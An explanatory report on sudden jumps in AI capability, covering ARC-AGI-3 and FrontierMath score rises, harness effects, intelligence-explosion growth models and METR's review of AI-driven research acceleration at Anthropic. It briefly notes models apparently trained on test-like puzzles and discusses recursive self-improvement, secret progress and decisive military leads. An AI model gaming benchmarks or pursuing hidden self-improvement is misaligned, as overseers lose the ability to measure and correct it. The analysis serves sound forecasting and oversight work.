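### The sharpest rises on single tests

Scores on single benchmarks have moved far more abruptly than the index. The most dramatic cases come from ARC-AGI, a series of tests from the ARC Prize Foundation. In the original version, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to find the rule that turns one grid into the other. General-purpose language models took four years to go from 0 to 5 percent. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 percent, or 87.5 percent with 172 times as much computing power. François Chollet, who designed the test, called this "a surprising and important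 step-function increase", in a statement that Willison (2024) reproduced.

The rise looks less abrupt when specialised systems are included. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the winner of a 2020 competition reached about 20 percent with brute-force search, and that the best entry in 2024 got 53.5 percent. OpenAI had also trained o3 on the test's public examples.

The foundation released ARC-AGI-2, the test's successor, in March 2025. By July 2026, about sixteen months later, Claude Opus 5 had scored 90.4 percent on it, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). Some of that score may come from training on similar puzzles, which the foundation suspects companies' models have done in huge numbers, deliberately or not. It noticed that Google's Gemini 3 used the test's code for colours in its reasoning, although the prompt hadn't mentioned the code.

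ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal. The foundation considered a game only if at least two of ten members of the public solved it completely on their first try. When the test came out in March 2026, the best AI model scored half a percent.

| 2026 | Model | Score on ARC Prize's own harness |
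|---|---|---|
| March (launch) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.5 to 62.7 percent in under six months, the steepest rise in this part of the record. This surprised ARC Prize, which built the test. It writes in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that it had expected people to still need fewer moves than AI systems. It calls Astra "a noticeable step-function change in frontier model capabilities" but doesn't claim that Astra is AGI.

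The scoring rule makes the curve steeper. A model's score on a level is the square of its efficiency, which is the number of moves a typical successful person needs divided by the number the model needs. If a person needs 20 moves, a model scores (20/100)² = 4 percent with 100 moves, 16 percent with 50, and 64 percent with 25, so each halving of the moves quadruples the score. A model that would need 101 moves scores zero, because the foundation stops each attempt at five times the human figure. Levels also come in order and later ones count for more, so in a game of five levels, a model stuck on the second can earn at most a fifteenth of the points.

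Squaring can't be the main explanation, though, because ARC Prize found that frontier models rarely become efficient gradually. Once a model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person, and until then it wastes many moves. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a game in which Opus 4.8 cleared three levels and then spent about 490 moves on the fourth, cycling through five theories that contradicted each other. The score therefore mostly reflects how many levels a model figures out, and a single wrong idea early in a game can keep it from clearing any later level.

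Even so, no single model accounts for the rise. If one treats the scores as probabilities, which they strictly aren't, the odds of success rose about 5.6-fold from Opus 4.8 to Sol, 5.1-fold from Sol to Opus 5 and 3.9-fold from Opus 5 to Astra. These large steps were fairly similar in size and all came within three months.

### Harnesses

A harness is the software around a model that controls what information the model receives, what it retains and which tools it can use. ARC Prize keeps its standard harness plain so that every company's model faces the same conditions, but this harness turned out to be a bad fit for some models.

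OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent after changes to the harness, with no change to the model. The public games are easier than the ones used for the official scores. The original harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each turn from a list of past moves and short notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI changed the harness to keep the reasoning and summarize older material instead of deleting it.

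OpenAI had an obvious interest in this result, but Chollet largely accepted the point. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he ruled out harnesses built for the test but allowed general settings that any customer can switch on. ARC Prize then ran Astra both with OpenAI's settings and on the standard harness. With OpenAI's settings, it scored 99.9 percent, and 96.7 percent even with its reasoning effort set to none. On the standard harness, it scored 35.2 percent with reasoning effort set to none and only 17.5 percent with it set to low, which shouldn't happen if the test cleanly measures ability.

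Comparing scores across the two harnesses makes the jump look much bigger than it does on either one alone. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces how a comparison of Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent spread through the press, including TNW's own coverage. On the same harness, Astra scored 62.7 percent and Sol 7.8 percent. Nvidia built a harness that took Opus 5 from 30.2 percent to clearing every level. Part of the ability that seemed to arrive with Astra in September was therefore already present in models released in July, but an ordinary test run had not revealed it.

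AI capabilities can jump when a change to the software around a model, called a harness, unlocks an ability that the model already had but nobody had managed to use. The improvement can reach every customer at once, with no new training run to give warning. However, gains from a hand-built harness may not carry over to other tasks. A harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score on one game from 0 to 97.1 percent, but on another game the model scored 0 with or without it.

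The scores of 0.5 and 62.7 percent aren't perfectly comparable either. On 14 April the foundation changed the human standard from the second-best player to the median one, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026). The paper's later revision describes the new rule and gives Opus 4.6's score as 0.5 percent, so this change probably explains none of the rise. In June the foundation also rewrote the prompt, because GPT and Gemini models had been replying with only a move, without any notes for later use. It didn't retest the six earlier models. The safest starting point is therefore Opus 4.8, which was tested with the new prompt and scored 1.5 percent. Measured from there, the rise was faster, taking about three months.

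### FrontierMath and saturation

AI models went from solving few of the problems in FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch's set of mathematics problems, to solving nearly all of them in 14 months. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026), the best model scored about 5 percent when Epoch released the 50 problems in July 2025. In September 2026 Astra scored 97.6 percent and then solved the one problem that no AI had solved before, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

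These two scores come from different tests. In June 2026, Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* replaced the original set with 43 problems, as part of a revision that dealt with errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems. An error in the answer key can make a correct solution count as wrong, so the old set may have lowered every model's score. But this can't explain much of the rise, because dropping seven unsolved problems would lift a score of 5 percent only to about 6 percent. The corrections matter much more for high scores, because a model can't get close to 100 percent on a test when some of the answers in the key are wrong.

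Saturation changes the shape of the curve even if the problems stay the same. For its mathematics index, Epoch AI uses a standard formula for the chance that a model answers a question correctly:

chance = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Suppose that every question is equally hard and that ability grows by the same amount each quarter. With a suitable choice of units, the score goes 5, 12, 27, 50, 73, 88, 95 percent. It rises 23 points in each of the two middle quarters but only 7 in each of the first and last. Someone who started following the scores at 12 percent would report an acceleration, and someone who started at 73 would report a slowdown, even though ability grew steadily throughout. A set of only very hard problems is especially likely to produce this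 pattern because models tend to start solving them at about the same time.

Published scores are noisy as well. According to TNW, Fortune found that OpenAI changed five figures in its launch post for Astra after publishing it. OpenAI changed the FrontierMath score it gave for a rival model, Claude Fable 5.1, from 87.8 percent to 78 percent and finally to 83 percent. An apparent ten-point jump between two models may be only noise of this kind.

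### Leaps that the measures would miss

Broad measures barely reflected the rise on ARC-AGI-3. Astra was close to trend on the ECI. On another combined index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, it first scored 61, the same as the model it replaced, though the company rebuilt that index with harder tasks the next day. These results are decent evidence that Astra wasn't a leap in general ability, but weak evidence against a leap in a narrow one. One such ability is finding flaws in software, which Mitre's "splendid first cyber strike" depends on. Todd counts 37 benchmarks in the ECI, so a model that became ten times better at finding these flaws, and no better at anything else, would hardly move the index.

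A straight line in ECI points means only that models keep beating harder benchmarks at a regular pace. It doesn't prove that ability in any deeper sense grows steadily. The essay *General capability* compares the index to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 isn't the same gain as going from 85 to 100.

Even a large leap could look small on current tests. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 and Tier 4 are both close to full marks, so neither can show much improvement beyond Astra. Until someone writes harder tests, the lack of a visible jump in top scores is only weak evidence that there hasn't been one.

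Some of these measurement problems would be cheap to fix. ARC Prize declined to retest its six earlier models because it would have cost about $40,000, a small sum given the decisions people base on such scores. Running old models on each new harness, the software around a model, would show how much of a gain came from the model itself. Scoring each step of a long task would show whether a sudden success followed years of gradual improvement.

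The delay is harder to fix, because a change in the trend becomes clear only after several more models have come out. The first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, and Epoch published its full test of the acceleration nineteen months later, in April 2026. By then, programmers had been using successors to those first models at work for more than a year.

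## How AI research by AI could produce a sudden leap

People have done most of the research behind AI so far, and the best-documented jump in AI performance equaled less than two years of progress. If AI takes over the research, each improvement could make the next one arrive sooner. Ships, bombs and superconductors also improved in sudden jumps, but they could not speed up their own development in this way.

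The idea goes back at least to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined a machine that could far outdo any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" (quoted in Eth and Davidson, *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, 2025).

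AI that does AI research would not necessarily produce a sudden leap. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that improvements may get harder to find faster than machines get better at finding them. Suppose each machine is twice as good at research as the one before, but the next improvement takes four times as much work. Each generation then takes twice as long as the last, so progress slows even though machines do all the research.

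### Arguments for a leap

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, argued for a sudden leap in a 2008 blog debate with the economist Robin Hanson. He expected a single project's AI to pull far ahead of everyone else's in weeks or hours. He based this partly on evolution. A human brain is only about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same design, yet only humans build spacecraft. Yudkowsky inferred that a modest improvement to a mind can make it enormously more capable. He also argued that an AI rewriting its own program would improve its ability to make further improvements, whereas evolution had worked in much the same way throughout.

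He also used the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942, as an example of a threshold. The team stacked uranium and graphite in layers, and the reaction died out as long as each neutron produced, on average, less than one new neutron. When the average reached 1.0006, the reaction began to double about every two minutes. The team had worked at a steady pace, but the reaction started to grow instead of dying out once the average passed 1.

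AGI could also depend on one missing insight. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that learns from very little data and keeps learning while people use it. An insight that made training 100 times as efficient would equal about four years of software progress at the threefold annual rate they use, but less than two years of overall progress, because companies have also been increasing the computing power used in training four- to fivefold a year. New ideas often work poorly at first, and reasoning models, the biggest recent one, put the frontier only about a year ahead of its trend.

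An insight would have a larger effect if the hardware to exploit it already existed. If AGI needs only a better program, its developer could run huge numbers of copies as soon as the program is finished, whereas the first copies would be few and expensive if AGI needs better hardware. Eth and Davidson think that soon after a company can automate AI research, it will be able to run many times more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers.

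Spare hardware would help less if better software needs more hardware. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that algorithmic progress has mostly helped models trained at large scale. In an extreme version of this, where A is the level of software and T is training compute,

capability = min(A, T) × T

If A and T are both 10, capability is 100. Raising A to 1,000 leaves capability at 100 until the company gets more chips. Another possible explanation, and a more worrying one, is that researchers found algorithms suited to large scale because they expected computing power to keep growing. If so, researchers limited to fixed hardware might find algorithms that use it much better.

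### The case for continuity

Hanson doubted that one project could advance faster than the rest of the world. He thought most innovation consists of many small improvements that firms copy and buy from each other, so a project that tried to do everything itself would fall behind. But in his 2008 article *Economics of the Singularity*, he noted that growth had sped up enormously with farming and again with industry, and that after another such change the world economy might double in a month or less. He expected this growth to spread across the economy instead of staying in one laboratory.

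In 2017 Yudkowsky pointed to AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side. Given only the rules of Go, DeepMind's program taught itself in days to beat the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Hanson replied that mastering one board game was weak evidence about general intelligence. Language models have since provided some evidence for each side. One general method produced a very wide range of skills, as Yudkowsky would have expected, but several companies have kept pace with one another by making many improvements, as Hanson would have expected.

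In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, Paul Christiano argued that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will build a slightly worse one. That earlier AI would already be valuable enough to transform the economy, and companies would compete to build it. He thought the comparison with chimpanzees was misleading because evolution hadn't been selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science. AI companies have been trying to make useful systems, so they are less likely to have missed such a large gain.

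Christiano also proposed a test under which takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. At 3 percent growth, output takes about 23 years to double, while doubling in four years requires 19 percent a year. Even his slow takeoff would be faster than any growth the world economy has had.

In a 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky objected that regulation and slow adoption could keep AI's effects out of the economic figures until very late. This is a good objection because Christiano's test depends on both what AI can do and how quickly people use it. If models improved smoothly for years while most businesses ignored them, and then everyone adopted them at once, output could fail the test without any jump in ability.

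In 2018, Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts reviewed about a dozen arguments for a jump in progress around AGI. None convinced them that a jump was much more likely for AGI than for any other technology. They answered Good's argument by saying that feedback loops are common and rarely come to dominate the world. For example, engineers have for decades used computers to design better computers. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* also starts from the point that AI is only one of many such loops.

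But the older loops depend on human engineers, and a company can't double its number of good engineers with a software update, as it might with automated researchers. Whether AI research by AI differs from the older loops depends on how much research effort each improvement adds and how much harder the next one is to find.

### The growth equation

Economists have a standard model of how research produces technology, which they can apply to AI software:

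dA/dt = c·R^λ·A^(1−β)

A is the level of software, R is research effort, and c is a constant. One way to measure A is by how little computing power it takes to reach a given level of ability. The left-hand side is how fast A is improving.

The exponent λ describes how much extra effort speeds up research. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the pace, but if λ is 0.6, it multiplies the pace by only 2^0.6, or about 1.5. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, explains why doubling the effort can fail to double the pace. Two identical factories make twice as many goods as one, but two teams that write the same paper have made only one discovery, so more researchers help only if they can divide the work.

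The exponent β describes how much harder improvements get as software gets better. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate = c·R^λ·A^(−β)

If β is 0.5, making the software four times as good halves the growth rate unless research effort increases.

Suppose now that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many researchers, so R grows in proportion to A. Replacing R with A, and absorbing the proportion into c, gives

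growth rate = c·A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as the software improves. Economists usually write this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β is called the return to research. If r is exactly 1, progress stays exponential, and if r is below 1, the growth rate falls.

Each doubling of A takes 2^−(λ−β) times as long as the one before. When r is above 1, the doublings keep getting shorter, and infinitely many of them fit into a finite time:

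total time = first doubling / (1 − 2^−(λ−β))

The table uses a first doubling of four months.

| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 | λ = 1, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| r | 1.2 | 2 |
| Length of each doubling | 7% shorter than the last | 29% shorter than the last |
| First five doublings, in months | 4.0, 3.7, 3.5, 3.2, 3.0 | 4.0, 2.8, 2.0, 1.4, 1.0 |
| Improvement after 12 months | 9-fold | 68-fold |
| Time until the formula reaches infinity | 4 / 0.067 = about 60 months | 4 / 0.293 = about 14 months |

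Steady four-month doublings would give an 8-fold improvement in a year. The slower case would give a 9-fold improvement, which is so close that an engineer would have trouble telling after a year that progress had become runaway. In the faster case, it would be obvious.

Although r determines whether progress speeds up, the difference between λ and β determines how quickly. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.3, r is also 2, but the formula reaches infinity after 21 months instead of 14.

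Progress could come in a burst even if r is below 1, because automation could make the first doubling very short. In one of Eth and Davidson's examples, r is 0.9 and the first doubling takes three days. Measured at the 2025 rate, AI would make about five years' worth of progress in the first year, one and a half years' worth in the second, and one year's worth in the third.

### Why the formula breaks down

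No real process can reach infinity, so the formula must stop working before 60 or 14 months. In the faster case, the tenth doubling takes about five days, but training a new AI system can take months. Eth and Davidson think developers could use better algorithms to shorten training runs, which might put off this limit. Better algorithms can't remove every limit, though, because a fixed stock of chips can run only a finite number of different programs, and signals take time to cross a chip.

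Returns could also fall long before software reaches any physical limit. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of code that uses 50 percent of a chip's capacity. No AI could make this code more than twice as fast. They expect "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves the parts of the work it is good at and then stalls on the others.

No one knows how far software could improve before progress stalls. Eth and Davidson see no good reason for the limit to lie just above human ability, since humans are only the first species on Earth able to do science. In their 2025 paper *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Thomas Houlden judged that such an explosion would probably compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, but was somewhat unlikely to compress more than ten.

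### Bottlenecks

If AI speeds up only part of the work, the rest limits the total gain. Suppose a share s of the work gets u times as fast and the rest stays the same:

total speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/u)

If half the work in a project gets ten times as fast, the whole project gets 1.8 times as fast. If that half takes no time, the whole project gets only twice as fast. Speeding up 90 percent of the work can give at most a tenfold gain, and speeding up 99 percent at most a hundredfold gain.

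These limits are among the better reasons to expect gradual progress. As a company went from automating half of its research to automating nearly all of it, it would see twofold gains and then tenfold gains. But a leap is still possible if the last few tasks are automated at the same time, because no remaining task would then limit the gains.

The limit can also rise gradually as AI improves. The 2026 paper *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes AI that does the same research with less computing power from AI that can do new kinds of research tasks. In its model, progress shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. If people must do 10 percent of the work, and that share halves whenever the technology improves fourfold, then by the simple formula one fourfold improvement would raise the limit from a tenfold gain to a twentyfold one. By design, the model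 leaves out any shortage of computing power for experiments.

Experiments may be the harder problem. Researchers have to test their ideas by training models, which takes chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90 percent of its research computing power on experiments in 2024 and 10 percent on final training runs. Automated researchers also run on chips, so a company with a fixed stock has to take computing power from other uses to run them.

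The effect depends on how well research labour can replace experiments. Economists often describe this with a formula in which L is research labour, K is computing power for experiments, and both are 1 today:

pace of progress = (½·L^ρ + ½·K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

If ρ is negative, each input limits what the other can do. As labour (L) grows without limit, L^ρ shrinks toward zero, so the pace can't exceed (½)^(1/ρ). The elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), restates ρ on another scale. When σ is zero, labour can't replace computing power at all.

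| ρ | σ | Greatest speed-up from unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1,024 times |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 times |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 4 times |
| −1 | 0.50 | 2 times |

The last row of this table shows the twofold limit from the simple bottleneck formula. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses ρ = −0.2 and gets a maximum of about 30 times today's pace. Changing ρ from −0.2 to −0.1 would raise the maximum more than thirtyfold, so ruling out an explosion this way requires knowing ρ very precisely.

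Nobody knows the value of σ, which measures how easily labour can replace computing power in AI research. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates it from data on AI companies. In the main model, labour and computing power are strong substitutes, so a shortage of chips need not stop an intelligence explosion. When Whitfill and Wu accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, σ was about zero, which means that extra labour without extra chips would achieve almost nothing. Their later paper with Cunningham calls these findings inconclusive.

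Which model is closer to the truth depends largely on whether small experiments reveal what will work in large AI models. If they do, more efficient algorithms let a company run many more tests on the same chips. If only experiments near the size of the best AI models are informative, each test needs more computing power as those models grow, and the company runs short of chips.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, uses a case between these extremes, in which labour and experiments matter equally and σ is 1. The pace of software progress then has no fixed limit, but it grows only with the square root of labour. Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling overall AI progress requires software to improve two to three times as fast, so researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast. Employing nine times as many researchers would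 help less, because the larger team would lose much of the gain to duplicated work and coordination.

### Estimates of the return to research

Researchers can estimate r from history. If software has been improving at a steady rate, rising effort must have exactly cancelled out the growing difficulty of finding improvements. In the growth-rate formula, this means that λ times the growth rate of R equals β times the growth rate of A. Rearranging gives

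r = λ/β = growth rate of software / growth rate of research effort

Eth and Davidson collected the estimates in the table below. The first five come from Epoch AI, and the last is their own rough calculation.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 (likely range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Data efficiency in reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logical satisfiability problems | 3.5 |
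| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

They consider computer vision the most relevant to today's AI. They then allow that r could be up to twice as high because improvements made after training add to those made in training, and perhaps twice as high again because AI gains new abilities as well as efficiency. Their best guess, which is highly uncertain, is that r lies between 1 and 4.

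This guess may be too high. The computer-vision estimate measures effort by counting researchers, but those researchers were also getting more computing power. If that computing power contributed to the research, effort grew faster than the number of researchers, and r is lower. The two possible doublings are also much less reliable than the estimates they multiply.

Cunningham and colleagues include computing power in research effort. They take software efficiency as tripling each year and effort as tripling too, which gives

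r = ln 3 / ln 3 = 1

This is exactly on the threshold. But the simple model assumed that doubling the level of software doubles research effort, which isn't true while people still do much of the work. They therefore estimate how strongly better AI raises research effort. By their figures, software has to become about 2.7 times as efficient to add 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). With r at 1, progress would keep speeding up by itself only if each point raised research effort by at least about 15 percent (1/6.5).

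The actual gain appears to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Estimates from that time varied and didn't clearly show that AI sped up engineering work. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold speed-up. Going from no speed-up to fourfold over 16 points works out to about 9 percent a point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). Cunningham and colleagues think even this is probably an overestimate, because employees exaggerate and research involves more than the tasks that AI speeds up. They conclude that the loop is getting stronger but isn't yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration.

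The conclusion depends heavily on the figure for software progress. The paper also lists a newer estimate from Epoch AI of tenfold progress a year when all kinds of software improvement count. With that figure and everything else unchanged, r is ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1, and the threshold falls from 15 percent to about 7, so the 9 percent would be enough. But research effort has probably been growing faster than threefold a year lately, which would lower r again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

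So the September 2026 calculation is poor evidence that an explosion is far off. In a July note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill themselves called an earlier version "very loose" and wrote that they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The calculation also averages over more than a year, and METR's later estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled suggests the loop may have strengthened since.

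Better evidence would probably have to come from inside AI companies. Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the existing data and assumptions are shakier than most people realise. A company could give randomly chosen teams more researchers or more chips and see which teams made more progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the cheaper option of asking managers to estimate how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

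### A fast takeoff without a discontinuity

Eth and Davidson stress that the explosion they describe needs no discontinuous jump. Ordinary improvements feed into the next ones, and each model is somewhat better than the last. In the faster case in the table, software improves 68-fold in twelve months, which would have taken about 24 months at the original pace. After that year, the company would be only about a year ahead of its old trend. A discontinuity, which the discovery of a missing insight might cause, would put the company that far ahead in one step.

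Progress that was gradual inside the company could still look sudden to outsiders. If the company withheld its new models for that year and then released the latest one, customers and rival governments would see the whole gain at once.

For AGI to make existing systems obsolete, AI only has to improve faster than the owners of those systems can respond, which could happen in a fast but continuous takeoff. Making them obsolete literally at once would require a discontinuity or progress that was kept secret. In a continuous takeoff that everyone can follow, armies and hospitals could start using the intermediate models, so the systems that AGI eventually displaced might be much better than today's.

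For military systems, the lead over rivals matters more than the speed of improvement. If a rival is six months behind and progress continues at steady four-month doublings, the leader's software is always 2.8 times as good. After a year, it is 3.3 times as good in the slower runaway case and 21 times as good in the faster one, with the rival still six months behind. A small lead is therefore likely to become decisive only if r is well above 1 and the rival can't copy or steal the improvements.

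To make existing systems obsolete, the acceleration would also have to reach the abilities they are used for. Cunningham and colleagues think near-term acceleration is more likely in narrow areas such as coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Progress in those areas might be enough for AI to keep improving its own algorithms. An AI that had become superhuman at this work could threaten any military network with a flaw in its code, but it might be little better than existing systems at recognising a camouflaged tank or caring for a confused patient.

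## What has been measured of AI speeding up AI research

Whether AI could produce a leap by doing AI research depends on facts that AI companies mostly keep private, such as how fast their unreleased models are improving and how much AI contributes to that. METR staff examined these facts at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. On 5 November they reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI.

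### METR's findings at Anthropic

Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal surveys, and figures on computing power, staff numbers, code output and spending on AI agents. METR also interviewed about 15 employees, according to Zvi, who quotes the report at length. In exchange, Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access to their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

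The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which includes some private benchmarks. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Overall, METR thinks that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It makes sense that this range is wider than the confidence interval, which accounts for noise in the scores but not for doubts about whether the index measures the right things.

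METR is confident that training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Anthropic was already using more computing power each year before October 2025, so compute could explain the faster progress only if its growth had sped up, which METR ruled out. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's best guess that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. The pace on the index rose by 90 percent, and 80 percent of that is 72 percent, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast, the figure Lifland and colleagues used in their November forecast.

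Cotra points out that the 80 percent is hard to check because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. The figure also applies only to October 2026. METR thinks other causes probably played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025. Anthropic's account from April fits this. According to Zvi's *Claude Mythos #3*, the company interviewed the people involved and attributed the gains it could identify in the Mythos preview to human research. Tadepalli's suspicion that Anthropic gave its researchers much more computing power for experiments may also still be right, because METR's confident finding covers only the computing power used for training.

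METR saw no evidence that a shortage of data, computing power or new algorithmic ideas would stop further progress in the next 12 months, and concluded that there is a significant risk of even faster acceleration. METR isn't confident in this finding because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the finding.

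### Reasons for doubt

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The full report was about 100 pages long, and outsiders have to trust METR's reading of the redacted parts. METR acknowledges that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that even the researchers on both sides who saw everything were very unsure how to combine it (METR's summary is reproduced in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*).

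The index also consists mostly of tasks that a computer can grade. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* (Chan and Huamani) reports METR's caveat that the acceleration might not extend to "messy" tasks, which are harder to define. Progress on tasks such as planning a research programme could have continued at the same pace.

The third problem is the baseline, since a ratio of 1.9 can come from a fast year or from slow earlier years. METR lists reasons why Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low. If a more typical rate for those years were 30 percent higher, the acceleration would be 1.9 / 1.3, or about 1.5.

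METR's estimate could also be too low. Some growth rates seem to have risen again recently, and the index has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' effects in the real world. These points are fair, but they don't help much to explain what caused the growth, which is where the published evidence is weakest. The doubling on gradable tasks is fairly well supported, but the claim that AI caused most of it is an informed guess by people who saw more evidence than they could publish.

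### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company will handle risks as its models become more capable. It includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Under the version in force since July 2026, as Cotra describes it, Anthropic meets the threshold if progress is, or is about to become, twice as fast as the fastest rate the company sustained before AI contributed much to its research. AI must also plausibly be the cause, rather than faster growth in computing power or another input.

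Anthropic's public position changed a great deal in seven months. Some of the statements below come from system cards, documents in which a company describes a model and its safety tests.

| 2026 | Document | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| April | System card for the Mythos preview | "well short of" a sustained doubling due to AI |
| August | Public risk report | Understated the acceleration, in METR's view |
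| September | System card for Opus 5.5 | A speed-up of at least 1.5 times |
| Before 5 November | System card for Haiku 5.5 | A speed-up of 1.7 times |
| Early November | Amended share prospectus | "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| About 10 November | System card for Mythos 5.2 | Threshold not met |

METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the company hadn't adequately supported its conclusion about AI research, partly because a staff survey it cited provided little evidence. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research would speed up substantially before AI could do all of it. KSL reports that by August METR had compared the public risk report with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

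Anthropic admitted in the prospectus that it hadn't always recognised such accelerations immediately and might miss one again. It also stressed that it hadn't found any current model to be over the threshold, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch report. The prospectus is therefore a warning about the near future.

Cotra thinks Anthropic has already met it. METR's estimate of 1.9 is slightly below 2, but the margin of error extends well above 2, and the policy also counts acceleration that Anthropic merely expects. Her argument is weakest on the baseline, because the policy requires a comparison with the fastest rate Anthropic sustained before AI helped much, while METR compared the past year with a period that may have been slow. If Anthropic had an earlier, faster stretch, the ratio under the policy is lower than 1.9.

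The Mythos 5.2 decision is harder to defend. Anthropic released the model within days of METR's report and concluded in the system card that it had not met the threshold. Zvi objects in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the model is a variant of an internal model, Model 3, whose abilities are reasonably close to those of Model 4, the model behind METR's estimate. Anthropic can argue that customers have a weaker system, since an early version of Model 3 was better at AI research than the released version. But the threshold concerns the pace of the whole company, whose staff can use all of its models at once. Clearing each released model separately could leave that pace unassessed for months.

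Anthropic could gain or lose financially from evidence that AI is speeding up AI research. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public in November. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi's reading of the prospectus, describes its core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement. Investors who accept that plan would welcome evidence of acceleration, but regulators might see it as a reason to intervene.

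Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied to METR's report the day it came out. He agreed with many of its conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also promised a report of Anthropic's own analysis, including its position on the threshold.

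### Why self-reported gains are weak evidence

In October, Anthropic employees who used the strongest internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. According to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, that was twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence because they came from informal polls that people answered with little effort.

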